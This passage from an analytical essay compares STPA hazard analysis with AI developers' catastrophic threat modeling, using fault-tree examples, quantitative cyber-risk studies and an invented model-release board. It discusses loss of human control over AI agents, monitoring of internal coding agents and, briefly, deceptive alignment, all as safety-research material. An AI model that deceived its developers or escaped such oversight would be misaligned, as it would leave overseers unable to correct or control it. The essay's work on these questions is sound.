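Something very similar had already happened at Warsaw in September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in a crosswind on a wet runway. Thomas (2018), who co-wrote the handbook, describes the accident in a set of slides. The aircraft's software checked for at least 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. One side of the aircraft touched down first, and the wheels slid on the water. The wheel brakes did not deploy for 4 seconds, and the reverse thrusters did not deploy for 9, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had worked as designed. The crash shows that the handbook's scenario is realistic, but the handbook came out long afterward, so the scenario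 is not evidence of foresight.

In another scenario, the BSCU correctly sends the Brake command after landing, but the wheel brakes do not respond because an earlier command put them into an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU. This also leads to H-4.1, even though Autobrake did what C-1 requires. If the analysis covers security, the analyst asks whether an attacker could have caused the same situation.

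Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes such as "wheel speed sensor failure" without describing the scenario they are part of. An analyst who does this ends up with something close to FMEA's list of single failures and may miss combinations of causes.

Even with this guidance, writing scenarios depends heavily on the analyst's skill and imagination. In *Engineering a Safer World*, which describes an earlier version of STPA, Leveson calls the search for causes the usual "magic" step in hazard analysis, but says STPA offers help with it. Thomas has since developed a more formal procedure for this step. The goals listed in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) include more guidance for new practitioners who get stuck and a way for reviewers to find gaps, which suggests that beginners found the 2018 instructions too loose. According to *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024), the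 procedure had been in testing for eight years, with examples from nuclear power, space and aviation.

### The finished requirement

The links connect a requirement to a loss. C-1 requires Autobrake to brake during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed. This prevents UCA-1, which would lead to insufficient deceleration (H-4.1). H-4.1 is part of H-4, in which the aircraft comes too close to other objects, and H-4 can lead to death or injury (L-1).

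The scenarios make the requirement more demanding. The BSCU could satisfy C-1 in every dry-runway test and still fail in the wet-runway scenario. The handbook does not give a further requirement for this case, but one could read: "The BSCU must detect touchdown within a set time, even if the wheels are sliding or one side lands first." This requirement would trace back to the scenario and, through UCA-1, to the same hazard and loss.

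Engineers would then have to reconcile this with their other requirements. After the Warsaw crash, Airbus lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons, which makes it easier for the software to recognise a landing. But Leveson and Thomas also derive a constraint that the BSCU must never command braking before touchdown, because doing so could burst a tyre or cause a loss of control. A stricter test for touchdown reduces the risk of braking in the air but may delay braking after landing. Engineers can use STPA to identify both dangers, but they still have to choose the threshold themselves.

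It also leaves the choice of safeguard to designers. Leveson advises them to eliminate a hazard if they can. If they cannot, they should try to make it less likely, then to stop it leading to a loss, and finally to limit the damage. Her example is a high-power electrical outlet behind a door. Running the circuit through the door eliminates the hazard, because opening the door breaks the circuit. A warning light is a weaker safeguard, and its bulb can burn out. Designers could have the light come on when the power is off, so that a dead bulb does not make the outlet look safe. Analysts have to examine each new safeguard this way because it may create new hazards.

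### Starting with the whole aircraft

Leveson and Thomas describe STAMP as working "top-down rather than bottom up", meaning that analysts begin with a very general description of the whole system and add detail later. Their first control structure for an aircraft contains only a pilot, the automated controls and the physical aircraft, and does not specify whether the pilot is on board. Analysts look for unsafe control actions at this level and derive broad requirements, for example that the pilot must command enough thrust to manoeuvre safely.

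They then repeat the analysis for how the aircraft slows down on the ground using its reverse thrusters, wheel brakes and spoilers (panels on the wings), then for the wheel brakes alone, and eventually for individual hydraulic valves. At the valve level, for instance, they find that the hydraulic controller must not open a certain shutoff valve during a fault that calls for alternate braking, because opening it would disable both normal and alternate braking. They could write this constraint only after the designers had chosen the valves.

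Starting with the whole aircraft helps analysts find dangerous interactions between its parts. For example, one constraint from the middle level is that the automatic braking system must not apply the wheel brakes while the engines are producing forward thrust. An engineer who studied only the brakes could easily miss this, since the engines would not be in the model. Starting early also lets engineers influence the design while changes are still cheap. Leveson and Thomas want the analysis to begin before a detailed design exists because, according to an old estimate they cite from 1984, engineers make 70–90% of safety-related design decisions during concept development.

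In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson also calls fault trees top-down, but considers them inadequate if they focus on component failure. STPA differs from them mainly in its control structure, which gives analysts a set of commands to examine one by one.

Some steps of an STPA run from the outcome toward its causes, and others run the other way. When analysts test the Brake command, they start with the command and ask whether it could lead to a hazard. To write a scenario, they start with the unsafe command and look for its causes. Either step may reveal a hazard they had missed, in which case they go back and revise their initial list.

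## Does starting from the catastrophe make threat modeling top-down?

AI developers who begin with a catastrophe appear to be doing the same thing as engineers who begin an STPA with a loss. Whether both are working top-down depends on which of three meanings the term has. It can mean starting from the unwanted outcome, reasoning from effect to cause, or starting with a whole system and adding detail about the parts later.

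### Three meanings of "top-down"

A method can be top-down in one of these ways without the others. Engineers who draw an event tree reason from cause to effect, even if they chose the initiating event because they feared a particular disaster. A fault tree starts with an outcome and leads back to its causes, but the outcome can be as narrow as an undetected fire in a cargo bay, so the engineer may never model the whole aircraft. STPA analysts start with losses and move from the whole aircraft to its valves, but they reason forward when they ask whether a command could lead to a hazard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) classifies fault trees as top-down and event trees as bottom-up, and gives STPA no direction. FMEA, which lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare classify as a forward search, is not top-down in any of these senses.

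Threat modeling most resembles top-down analysis in its starting point. Meta's analysts begin with catastrophic outcomes, while the Frontier Model Forum lets analysts begin with either a catastrophe or a model's capabilities, so a top-down start is allowed but not required. Some of the outcomes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, are also partway along the path to harm. Engineers draw this arrangement as a bow-tie diagram, with one critical event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on one side and an event tree of its consequences on the other. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for AI with "human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" at the centre.

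Readers usually cannot tell whether threat modelers reason from effect to cause, because developers publish scenarios rather than records of their workshops. An analyst might reason backward, asking what a group would have needed to release a chemical weapon, or forward, asking what a low-skilled group would do next with a model's help. Both approaches could produce the same written scenario. Cyber kill chains, for example, list an attacker's steps in the order they happen, whichever way the analyst found them.

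Threat modeling differs most from STPA in what it breaks into parts. Threat modelers break the attack into tasks, such as obtaining materials and completing laboratory work, whereas STPA analysts break up the system that is supposed to prevent the loss.

### The precedent of the fault tree

Fault trees are the best precedent for calling threat modeling top-down. H. A. Watson developed fault tree analysis at Bell Laboratories in 1962 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, and aviation and nuclear power later adopted it. Even Leveson, a critic of the method, calls it top-down, and it doesn't require a model of who controls what. If fault tree analysis counts as top-down hazard analysis, then lacking a control structure doesn't disqualify threat modeling.

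A small example shows how similar the reasoning can be. All the numbers in it are invented, and the causes are independent of one another. The top event is that attackers shut down a power plant within a year. They can do this in two ways, and both require malicious code that they can write only with an AI model's help:

- A: the model helps them write the code (probability 0.1);
- B: they find an unprotected server (0.2);
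- C: they get from the server to the plant's controls (0.5);
- D: an employee opens an infected file (0.05);
- E: they get from the employee's computer to the plant's controls (0.4).

The first path needs A, B and C, and has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01. The second needs A, D and E, and has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.002. Adding them gives 0.012, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases in which both paths succeed. Since the paths share A, the analyst should work out the chance that at least one of the remaining pairs succeeds and then multiply by the probability of A:

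P(top event) = 0.1 × [1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.05 × 0.4)] = 0.1 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.98] = 0.0118

Engineers call A-B-C and A-D-E minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event. A belongs to both, so removing it prevents both combinations. A developer that bases a capability threshold on one essential task reasons the same way.

Suppose the analyst overlooked a third path, in which the attackers bribe an insider (F) who shuts the plant down by hand (G). If the probability that both happen is 0.01, the total including this path is 1 − (1 − 0.0118) × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.0217.

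| Paths in the tree | With the model's help available | With A removed |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C and A-D-E | 0.0118 | 0 |
| A-B-C, A-D-E and F-G | 0.0217 | 0.01 |

Even with every number in the original tree correct, an analyst who missed the insider would report that removing A eliminates the risk, when it cuts the risk by a little more than half.

Removing A reduces the combined probability of the two original paths to zero only if the attackers have no other source of help. If they still had a 0.01 chance of getting the same code elsewhere, that probability would be 0.00118. The choice of baseline therefore determines how much of the danger developers attribute to the model.

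The example supports the comparison with fault trees. Slides from the University of Bremen rate top-down methods as good for finding the causes of a hazard and bad for detecting missing hazards. But in this example the analyst already had the hazard in mind and missed the insider as a cause, so calling an analysis top-down doesn't guarantee that it will find every cause.

A fault tree also differs from a typical threat model in how many routes to the catastrophe it covers. An engineer who draws an OR gate has to ask what else could produce the event above it and put each answer on its own branch. A threat model usually describes one route, which corresponds to a single cut set. A developer could write a good threat model for A-B-C without considering A-D-E. To claim the fault tree as a precedent, the developer would need a set of threat models for the same catastrophe and some account of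 how they fit together.

Even people who set out to draw a fault tree can leave it unclear how the causes combine. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilises an election. They connect convincing fake media and a failure of human oversight with AND, then add targeted delivery and amplification by recommendation algorithms with OR. They do not show how the gates are grouped, so on one reading amplification alone would be enough to destabilise the election, which is surely not what they meant.

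### Threat models with numbers

Some researchers have tried to give threat models the structure and numbers of a fault tree. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and several co-authors published a general method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), along with a first application. The paper objects that capability thresholds measure only the source of a risk. Murray and colleagues want to be able to say, for instance, that if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, they are 90% confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year.

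For misuse, they calculate the expected annual harm from a scenario as:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They work out the probability of success through a process "akin to" fault tree analysis. They start with the harmful event and keep breaking it into necessary or sufficient components until an expert could estimate the probability of each. Steps that must all succeed go under an AND gate, which multiplies their probabilities. Alternatives go under an OR gate, which gives the probability that at least one succeeds. A third gate, CHOICE, is for alternatives that exclude each other. For example, an attacker might steal data through a hidden network channel or through an insider with a USB stick, but trying one could expose the attacker and rule out the other.

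Murray and colleagues also discuss omitted paths. Models of this kind can include a "leak" term, the probability of success by a route the analysts did not model. In the invented example, a leak of 0.01 would have given the correct total of 0.0217 even though the analyst had never thought of the insider. Murray and colleagues do not claim to have included every path to success, but they set the leak to zero for simplicity. Another value would have been hard to choose, because analysts have no data on routes they have not thought of.

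Adding detail can make omissions more likely. An expert who estimates whether a government's hackers could get into a network can draw on knowledge of many routes without listing them. If analysts instead divide the question into separate routes, their estimate covers only the routes they list. They therefore stop dividing when choosing components would introduce more error than making a single overall estimate.

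In one check on their review process, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, although it comes from one reviewer. The check also tested whether he would notice a wrong number, which is probably easier than noticing a missing step.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks. They combined types of attacker, target and attack, then selected nine scenarios, favouring those that were historically common, realistic and likely to worsen with AI. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments.

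They considered using attack trees, the security equivalent of fault trees, but decided against them. An attack tree would have had to describe one particular network, data on particular networks are scarce, and experts might have had to supply an impossible number of estimates. The researchers instead used MITRE ATT&CK, a framework that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving from one computer to another. They treated each tactic in a scenario as necessary and allowed for alternatives only within some tactics. The result is closer to a single chain than to a full fault tree, and the experts have to account for most alternative routes in their heads.

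Human experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. These specialists estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a step in the attack if the hardest task its AI could solve was a particular benchmark task. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers then ran simulations that sampled repeatedly from the range of each estimate to produce a distribution for the total risk.

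With the best AI systems available in October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose the most for amateur phishing. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI able to solve every task in the two benchmarks. With the October 2025 systems, estimated risk fell in two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and government espionage. The AI estimators reasoned that current tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. However, they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages, so the decrease is at least partly a product of the method.

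In the one scenario that both human experts and AI estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were as much as 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, and the experts' estimated increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's. The finding that risk rose in seven of nine scenarios is therefore better evidence of what the method can produce than of real attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

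The numbers also leave out the developer's safeguards. The researchers assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, which in the invented example would mean setting the probability of A to 1. They note that another factor could represent the chance of getting past the safeguards, but they omitted it because determined attackers could already reach most capabilities. They also did not model how defenders might improve their own protection. A developer could not use these results to decide whether a particular safeguard was strong enough.

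SaferAI's researchers describe their method as choosing scenarios top-down and using data bottom-up to estimate each part. Their work shows that threat models can have much of the logic of a fault tree. But the researchers are outside the companies and propose the method as an improvement on capability thresholds, so their work is not evidence that developers' own threat models already have that logic.

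### Starting from losses but explaining them by attackers

Security researchers had already debated how to do top-down analysis when there is an attacker. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) presented STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to security, as a top-down process. They wanted analysts to focus less on threats as the immediate cause of losses and more on the structure that lets a system become vulnerable.

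Young and Leveson object that threat-led analysis makes prevention depend on knowing the attacker. Analysts identify likely attackers, work out their motives, abilities and targets, predict the routes they would take, and put barriers along those routes. Young and Leveson class this as bottom-up. If the analysts prepare for the wrong attacker, the barriers may not help. Preparing for the most sophisticated attacker may not be enough either, because a simple mistake in a system's requirements or procedures can let in a far less skilled attacker whom the analysts had ignored. The textbook chapter *Introduction to STPA‐Sec* also calls the standard practice of identifying threats and then generating solutions to them bottom-up.

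An STPA-Sec analysis begins with a short list of unacceptable losses. Analysts then identify the vulnerable states that could lead to those losses, draw the control structure and look for insecure commands, as they would look for unsafe ones in an ordinary STPA. They consider deliberate attacks only in the last step, when they write scenarios to explain how the insecure commands could come about. Until then, it does not matter whether a false sensor reading comes from a fault or an intruder, since either could cause a controller to issue a dangerous command. Young and Leveson's example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges. In their account, the controller had false information about the centrifuges' speed and commanded them to speed up when they were already at maximum speed.

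Catastrophic threat modeling falls between these two approaches. A developer that starts with mass deaths from a chemical weapon starts where Young and Leveson recommend. But its analysts then turn almost immediately to who the attackers are, how skilled they are and where they get stuck, which STPA-Sec leaves until last. The analysis isn't quite bottom-up, because it begins with a loss, but the objection to bottom-up analysis still applies. If analysts base a threshold on what a beginner needs, and the model turns out to help trained chemists most, the threshold could be in the wrong place.

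AI developers do have a reason to consider attackers early. STPA analysts assume the worst conditions outside the system, and for a widely available AI model those would include a skilled and determined attacker among its users. A developer that assumed such an attacker in every conversation might have to treat much of ordinary chemistry teaching as hazardous, unless it also studied what particular attackers lack. The two fields also protect different things. STPA-Sec aims to keep essential services running despite disruption, whereas an attacker may want an AI model to work normally.

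Meta's approach to loss of control is closer to STPA-Sec. Meta's analysts start with losing the ability to evaluate or monitor a model, partly because many routes to harm involve the same few control mechanisms. Young and Leveson make a similar argument for starting with vulnerabilities, which they expect to be far fewer than threats. Loss of control, where the analysis does not start from a human attacker, is therefore the part of Meta's framework that best fits their idea of top-down analysis.

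### What counts as the hazard?

People also disagree about direction because they use "hazard" to mean different things. The University of Bremen slides describe top-down methods as starting with an anticipated hazard and working backward to its causes. Whether threat modeling fits that description depends on which point along the path to catastrophe is called the hazard. The following table compares three definitions, using an invented example of a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon.

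| Source of the definition | What a hazard is | What it could be in the example |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | A system state that leads to a loss in worst-case conditions | The model is giving weapon-making help to people the developer has not vetted |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | A potential source of harm | The model's knowledge, or the toxic chemical itself |
| SaferAI's papers | The source of risk, often a model's capability, property or tendency | The model's ability to guide a beginner through the work |

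SaferAI's use of "hazard" is not entirely consistent. Touzet and colleagues define a hazard as the source of risk, but describe capabilities both as sources of risk and as proxies for hazard. They define threat modeling as a kind of risk modeling in which the path from hazard to harm usually involves an adversary who intends the harm. This definition is narrower than AI developers' use of the term, which also covers AI systems acting without a human attacker.

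A capability such as knowledge of chemistry would not normally count as a hazard in STPA, because the developer wants the model to have it for other purposes. Leveson and Thomas exclude "aircraft in flight" for the same reason. The hazard would be a particular state in which that knowledge becomes dangerous, such as the one in the first row of the table.

The definition of "hazard" can reverse the direction of the analysis. In STPA, the hazard is close to the loss, and analysts work backward from it. SaferAI's papers treat a capability as the hazard and follow the scenario forward from it to a harm. Working backward from a capability means asking how the model acquired it. Feakins and colleagues do this in a short example, tracing a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to information in its training data. Their analysis helps a developer decide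 how to train a model, but it does not show which capabilities a catastrophe would require.

Feakins and colleagues compare threat models to the "hazardous events" of Guide 51. The comparison makes sense when a scenario describes an event, such as a model giving someone working instructions for a weapon. It works less well in their own sample safety case, where the two hazardous events are weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Both are lasting properties of a model rather than events. Even specialists who want AI researchers to define hazards more consistently evidently find this distinction hard to maintain for AI.

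Goal misspecification means that developers give an AI system a goal that differs from what they actually want. Feakins and colleagues consider it a well-established hazard, but they also ask when it becomes severe enough to count as a hazardous event, and who should decide. It might become one once it causes billions of dollars in damage, once someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when the system is superintelligent and intentionally scheming.

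Guide 51 defines a hazardous event as any event that can cause harm, however small. If developers limit their analysis to catastrophes and apply that limit to hazards too, they would need to know how much damage a misspecified goal could do before deciding whether to analyse it. They might dismiss sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, as a minor problem without checking whether it could contribute to something worse.

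Starting from the loss avoids much of this difficulty. Analysts can apply the severity limit to the loss alone, for instance by considering only outcomes that kill thousands of people, and then include any cause that could lead there, however minor it looks on its own. They still have to find the path from a misspecified goal to those deaths. But unlike developers who start from a list of dangerous capabilities, they do not have to decide in advance that the goal is dangerous enough to examine.

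## Do threat models describe the controls that are meant to prevent the catastrophe?

AI developers' published threat models rarely mention the people and systems that are supposed to stop the catastrophe. Developers usually describe their safeguards in another part of the framework or in a separate document. Applying threat modeling and STPA to the same loss shows what a control structure would add.

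### One loss, analysed twice

This example is invented and does not describe any company's procedures. A developer hosts a model on its own servers, and customers use it over the internet. The loss is that many people die in an attack that the model helped with.

A threat modeler would start with the attackers, perhaps a small group with money and a motive but little laboratory training. The threat modeler would then break the group's project into tasks, find one the group cannot manage alone, and ask whether the AI model could help with it. This identifies a capability, such as guiding an untrained person through advanced laboratory work. It also suggests a capability threshold and a test, such as comparing how well beginners do with and without the AI model.

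An STPA analyst would start with the same deaths but then look for a hazard that the developer can control. Here the hazard is that the model gives substantial weapons help to unauthorised people. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the model must not give such people this help. The analyst then asks who enforces the constraint. This developer has three controllers:

- a release board, which decides whether customers may use a new version of the model, based on test results and reports from the two teams below;
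- a safeguards team, which runs the filters and monitoring and receives reports on how well they work;
- an account verification team, which decides who may use a less restricted version, based on evidence of who the applicants are and where they work.

Each controller has several commands. The board's most important one is "approve release", and the analyst tests it against STPA's four types of unsafe control action.

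| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The board does not approve an update that repairs a faulty safeguard, and customers keep using the old version | Must decide on safety repairs within a set time |
| Given | The board approves a version on the basis of tests of an earlier checkpoint | Must have test results for the version it approves |
| Mistimed | The board approves release before the safeguards are live | Must wait until the safeguards team confirms that they are running |
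| Wrong duration | The board lets a temporary approval continue after the conditions for it have changed | Must review a temporary approval whenever its conditions change |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and a later checkpoint may have abilities that an earlier one lacked. The prompt to consider a missing command is useful here because withholding approval usually looks like the cautious choice. The last type applies only because this board can grant temporary approval.

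The analyst next asks why the board might do these things. Suppose the testers finish on schedule, and the training staff then spend three more weeks improving the model. The test report gives the model's name but not the checkpoint. The board approves the release, believing that the testers examined the version it is approving. Everyone has followed the procedure, so the procedure must change to require that test reports identify the checkpoint and that the board compare it with the version awaiting release.

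Misunderstandings between the teams can have the same effect. The safeguards team may report that its filters are "ready", meaning that they have passed their tests, and the board may think they are switched on. The safeguards team may assume that the verification team checks every customer, when the verification team checks only those who apply for the less restricted version.

The threat modeler would probably not find any of these problems, because the attackers, their tasks and the help they need are the same in every case. Even if the threat model were accurate and the tests well designed, the group could still get help from a version that nobody tested.

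The STPA analyst, however, has not explained what counts as "substantial" help or what the testers should test for. A board that followed all four constraints could still approve a dangerous model if its testers had measured the wrong ability. That information has to come from a threat model or something like it. The two analyses start from the same deaths and produce quite different results:

| | Threat model | STPA |
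|---|---|---|
| People studied | A small group of attackers | The release board and two teams |
| What the analyst breaks down | The group's project, into tasks | The developer's safety arrangements, into commands and feedback |
| Point of danger | The model helps with a task the group cannot do alone | The board approves release in the wrong circumstances |
| Result | A capability threshold and a test | Constraints on the board and a list of what it needs to know |

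An experienced manager might write the same constraints without having heard of STPA, and a careful developer may already have them. The example shows what kind of result each method produces, not whether STPA finds more than a good manager would.

### What developers publish about their controls

Outsiders can partly check how much of a control structure developers make public. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the governance of a generic AI developer from public documents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied the use of AI coding agents inside the company, not attacks by customers. But many of the decisions they looked for are of the same kind as the release board's, such as who assesses catastrophic risk and who can halt the use of a model.

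They used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a relative of STPA. Engineers apply STECA to a concept of operations, an early document that sets out who will control a system, what they may do, and what information they will receive. AI developers do not publish such a document, so the researchers wrote one, drawing on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the reports that companies publish about their models, and Californian and European law.

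From this document they built a table in which each row records a controller, what it does, what it acts on, and what feedback it gets. They labelled each entry as explicit in the sources, implied by them, or absent. They recorded missing information about governance as absent instead of guessing, except for practices so common that nobody would take their omission to mean a company lacked them.

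The finished table has 21 rows and 15 controllers. Five are AI systems, such as automated monitors, four are technical infrastructure, and six are people or teams. Carlucci and colleagues derived about 50 items on completeness and consistency from the table. Many of the items concern whether a control that developers describe is fast enough or covers enough, so the total is not a count of missing controls.

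The sources had plenty of detail on everyday controls, including access restrictions, monitoring and the review of computer code. They had much less on who sets the policies and who coordinates the controllers. In four cases, the researchers found a control action but nobody named as responsible for it:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use of models and preparing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires;
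- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

They found a similar gap in how companies describe automatic controls. Companies describe mechanisms that enforce rules on what a coding agent may do, but not who writes and updates those rules.

The researchers also found that an executive responsible for safety can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, which corresponds to "approve release" in the invented example. Companies also say they can pause or restrict a model, which corresponds to "withdraw release", but the researchers could not find out who holds that power.

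This last finding seems to concern only pulling back a model that is already in use, because the researchers' table has the same executive making "scaling decisions", which include restricting how widely the company deploys a model. The researchers also marked the feedback as absent for both of the executive's decisions, so a reader knows who decides but not what that person learns before or afterwards. This less prominent gap may matter as much. In the invented example, the board had the authority it needed and made its mistake because of what the test report left out.

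Carlucci and colleagues count it as a finding when a company does not publish who is responsible for these controls, particularly where the law imposes a duty, because they expect outsiders to be able to verify that someone is carrying out that duty. They do not claim that the controls are missing in practice, since a company may have assigned all of them internally.

Because the researchers combined several companies' documents to describe a generic developer, a gap means that they found no answer in any of the documents, whereas a control in the table may come from a single company. The composite may therefore look more complete than any real developer's published record. The researchers also acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure. They used a language model to help read the material and checked its output by hand.

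### Whose losses count?

The invented example starts with deaths among the public, but most of the published work applying STPA to AI developers does not. Carlucci and colleagues list six losses, all to the developer: intellectual property, adherence to its own ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over its internal infrastructure or code. Mylius also lists six losses to the company, but notes that a full analysis could include losses to other stakeholders, such as damage to national security. Both studies draw the system boundary around the company.

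Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes. They treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder and assign loss of life to it. In their view, mixing the two levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. This concern is reasonable because a developer can change its own release procedure but cannot command the police or the public health service.

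However, a system's boundary does not determine whose losses count. A nuclear plant's engineers protect people outside the plant by preventing a release of radioactive material. Similarly, an AI developer could list deaths from an attack as a loss and look for a hazard inside its own system's boundary. The list of losses in Carlucci and colleagues' study is restricted because they define the stakeholders as AI developers and company executives.

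The choice of which losses to list can affect how a hazard is prioritized. Suppose the model contributes to a deadly attack but investigators never discover the connection. The company might lose no revenue, reputation or legal standing. An analyst who listed only company losses could then give the hazard a low priority, which listing the deaths would have prevented. An analyst who counted failure to follow safety policies as a loss might catch the problem, but only if the company's policies already prohibited that kind of help.

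*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats public harms as losses. A loss can be any harm that people want to avoid, including human extinction, economic collapse or authoritarian control. In the paper's worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read terrorism suspects' conversations and flag bomb threats. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat.

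The controllers in this example are the people who oversee the monitoring system. They can adjust the agent, update it or take it out of service. One unsafe control action is to take an inadequate agent out of service too late, and another is to return it to service because they wrongly believe it is safe. The analysis therefore traces public deaths to decisions that one agency can make, and it stays focused enough to use.

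The example is hypothetical, and the agency's situation differs from a model developer's. The agency has to detect attacks, and its AI agent is one of the defences. The developer of a general-purpose model also has to worry that the model will make an attacker more capable. Barrett and colleagues show that STPA can accommodate a loss to the public, but their example does not help a developer decide how much assistance to an attacker is too much.

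Analysts could also define the system to include more than one company. Leveson and Thomas give the example of airlines that each choose their own routes and landing times. If they all tried to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, there could be chaos, so air traffic control manages the airspace as a whole. AI developers could face a similar problem if an attacker got part of the necessary help from one company's model and part from another's. Each model might stay below its own developer's threshold, so an analysis of one company would not reveal the danger.

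Analysts have already applied STPA and its underlying accident model beyond single organisations. *Engineering a Safer World* includes a study of pharmaceutical safety that covers the approval and withdrawal of the drug Vioxx. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) presents a control structure for algorithms in public services that covers both how officials use them and the wider processes that keep them safe. One of its hazards is an algorithm whose workings nobody can follow, which affects the caseworker who relies on it, the citizen subject to the decision and the ombudsman who wants to know the reason for it. Mylius suggests that analysts preparing for serious incidents could include regulators and the companies that supply computing power in their analysis.

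Carlucci and colleagues' concern about diffuse analysis is most persuasive when the analyst draws a wider boundary. An analyst who includes several developers and a government may derive sensible constraints that no existing body has the power to enforce. Those constraints could be useful to a legislator, but a company deciding about a release next month still needs an analysis of its own controls.

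### Can STPA do the work of a threat model?

Including public losses would bring STPA closer to threat modeling, but developers also need threat models to decide which abilities to test for and when an ability is dangerous enough to require action. Barrett and colleagues intend their STPA-based framework to help people reason about controlling more capable systems, assuming that such systems exist, rather than to settle whether developers should train or deploy them. They add that the framework could still affect that decision, because designers who try to model the controls may realise that they cannot control the proposed system and should not build it.

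Mylius's demonstration also assumes that a threat model has already supplied a list of 18 hazards. He thinks an STPA can inform threat modeling in turn, since it may reveal an unsafe control action that depends on an AI model's abilities, and the developer may then need a new capability threshold.

The two methods are most similar on one hazard listed by Carlucci and colleagues, namely that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Their constraint for this hazard requires the developer to detect a mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or limit what the model may do. A capability threshold has much the same purpose. But the developer can detect a mismatch only by measuring the right capabilities, which the threat modeler has to choose.

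Developers could reply that threat models need not describe the controls, because other documents do. Frameworks attach safeguards to capability thresholds, and Carlucci and colleagues filled in most of their table from material that companies had published. They found named safety bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI, oversight by both companies' boards, and channels for employees to report concerns. Their sources on security describe measures such as requiring several people to approve access to the most sensitive assets. OpenAI had also reported that its monitoring of internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderately serious alerts over five months.

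The reply is a good answer to the claim that developers ignore controls, but it is less convincing as evidence that the controls work together. The developer in the invented example could truthfully list a release board, a safeguards team and account verification in its framework, and the board could still approve the wrong checkpoint. To find that mistake, someone has to follow the information from the testers to the board and ask what the board believes when it decides. Companies may do this privately, but a published list of safeguards does not show whether they have.

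Another objection is that attackers are not a controlled process. The release board cannot command them and gets no feedback from them. However, the board's commands act on the model, and the verification team's act on customers' accounts. The developer controls both the model and the accounts, so the analysis can still produce useful constraints. But the developer cannot learn which skills attackers lack from STPA's worst-case assumption about them.

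STPA-Sec considers attackers in its last step, but the studies of AI have made little use of this so far. The detailed analysis by Barrett and colleagues leaves out management, regulation, and people inside or outside the system who try to subvert the controls. In their bomb-threat example, they treat attackers mainly as a changing environment that the overseers may not keep up with. Mylius studies AI agents working inside a company, as do Carlucci and colleagues. None of the three studies analyses a person using a developer's model to plan an attack, although developers' most detailed threat models cover this case.

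How much a control structure adds also depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that hosts the model can add safeguards, close accounts or withdraw a version after customers have started using it. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), other people can run their own copies, and the safeguards and verification teams lose most of their influence over what happens next. The control structure then contains few commands to examine after "approve release". The board would rely more on the threat model to know which abilities to look for, and it could not undo an approval based on tests of the wrong checkpoint.

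## How could anyone tell that a threat model is missing?

A reviewer can check a written threat model for mistakes, but to find a danger that nobody thought of, the reviewer needs a separate list of what the analysts should have considered. STPA analysts generate such a list from their control structure, while AI developers mostly rely on people to notice what is missing.

### How STPA exposes a gap

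Suppose an AI developer's control structure contains 25 commands. The analyst checks each command against the four types of unsafe control action and records the results in a table with 25 × 4 = 100 cells. Every cell must contain either an unsafe control action or a note that there is none. If the analyst skips a cell, a reviewer can see the blank without knowing anything about AI.

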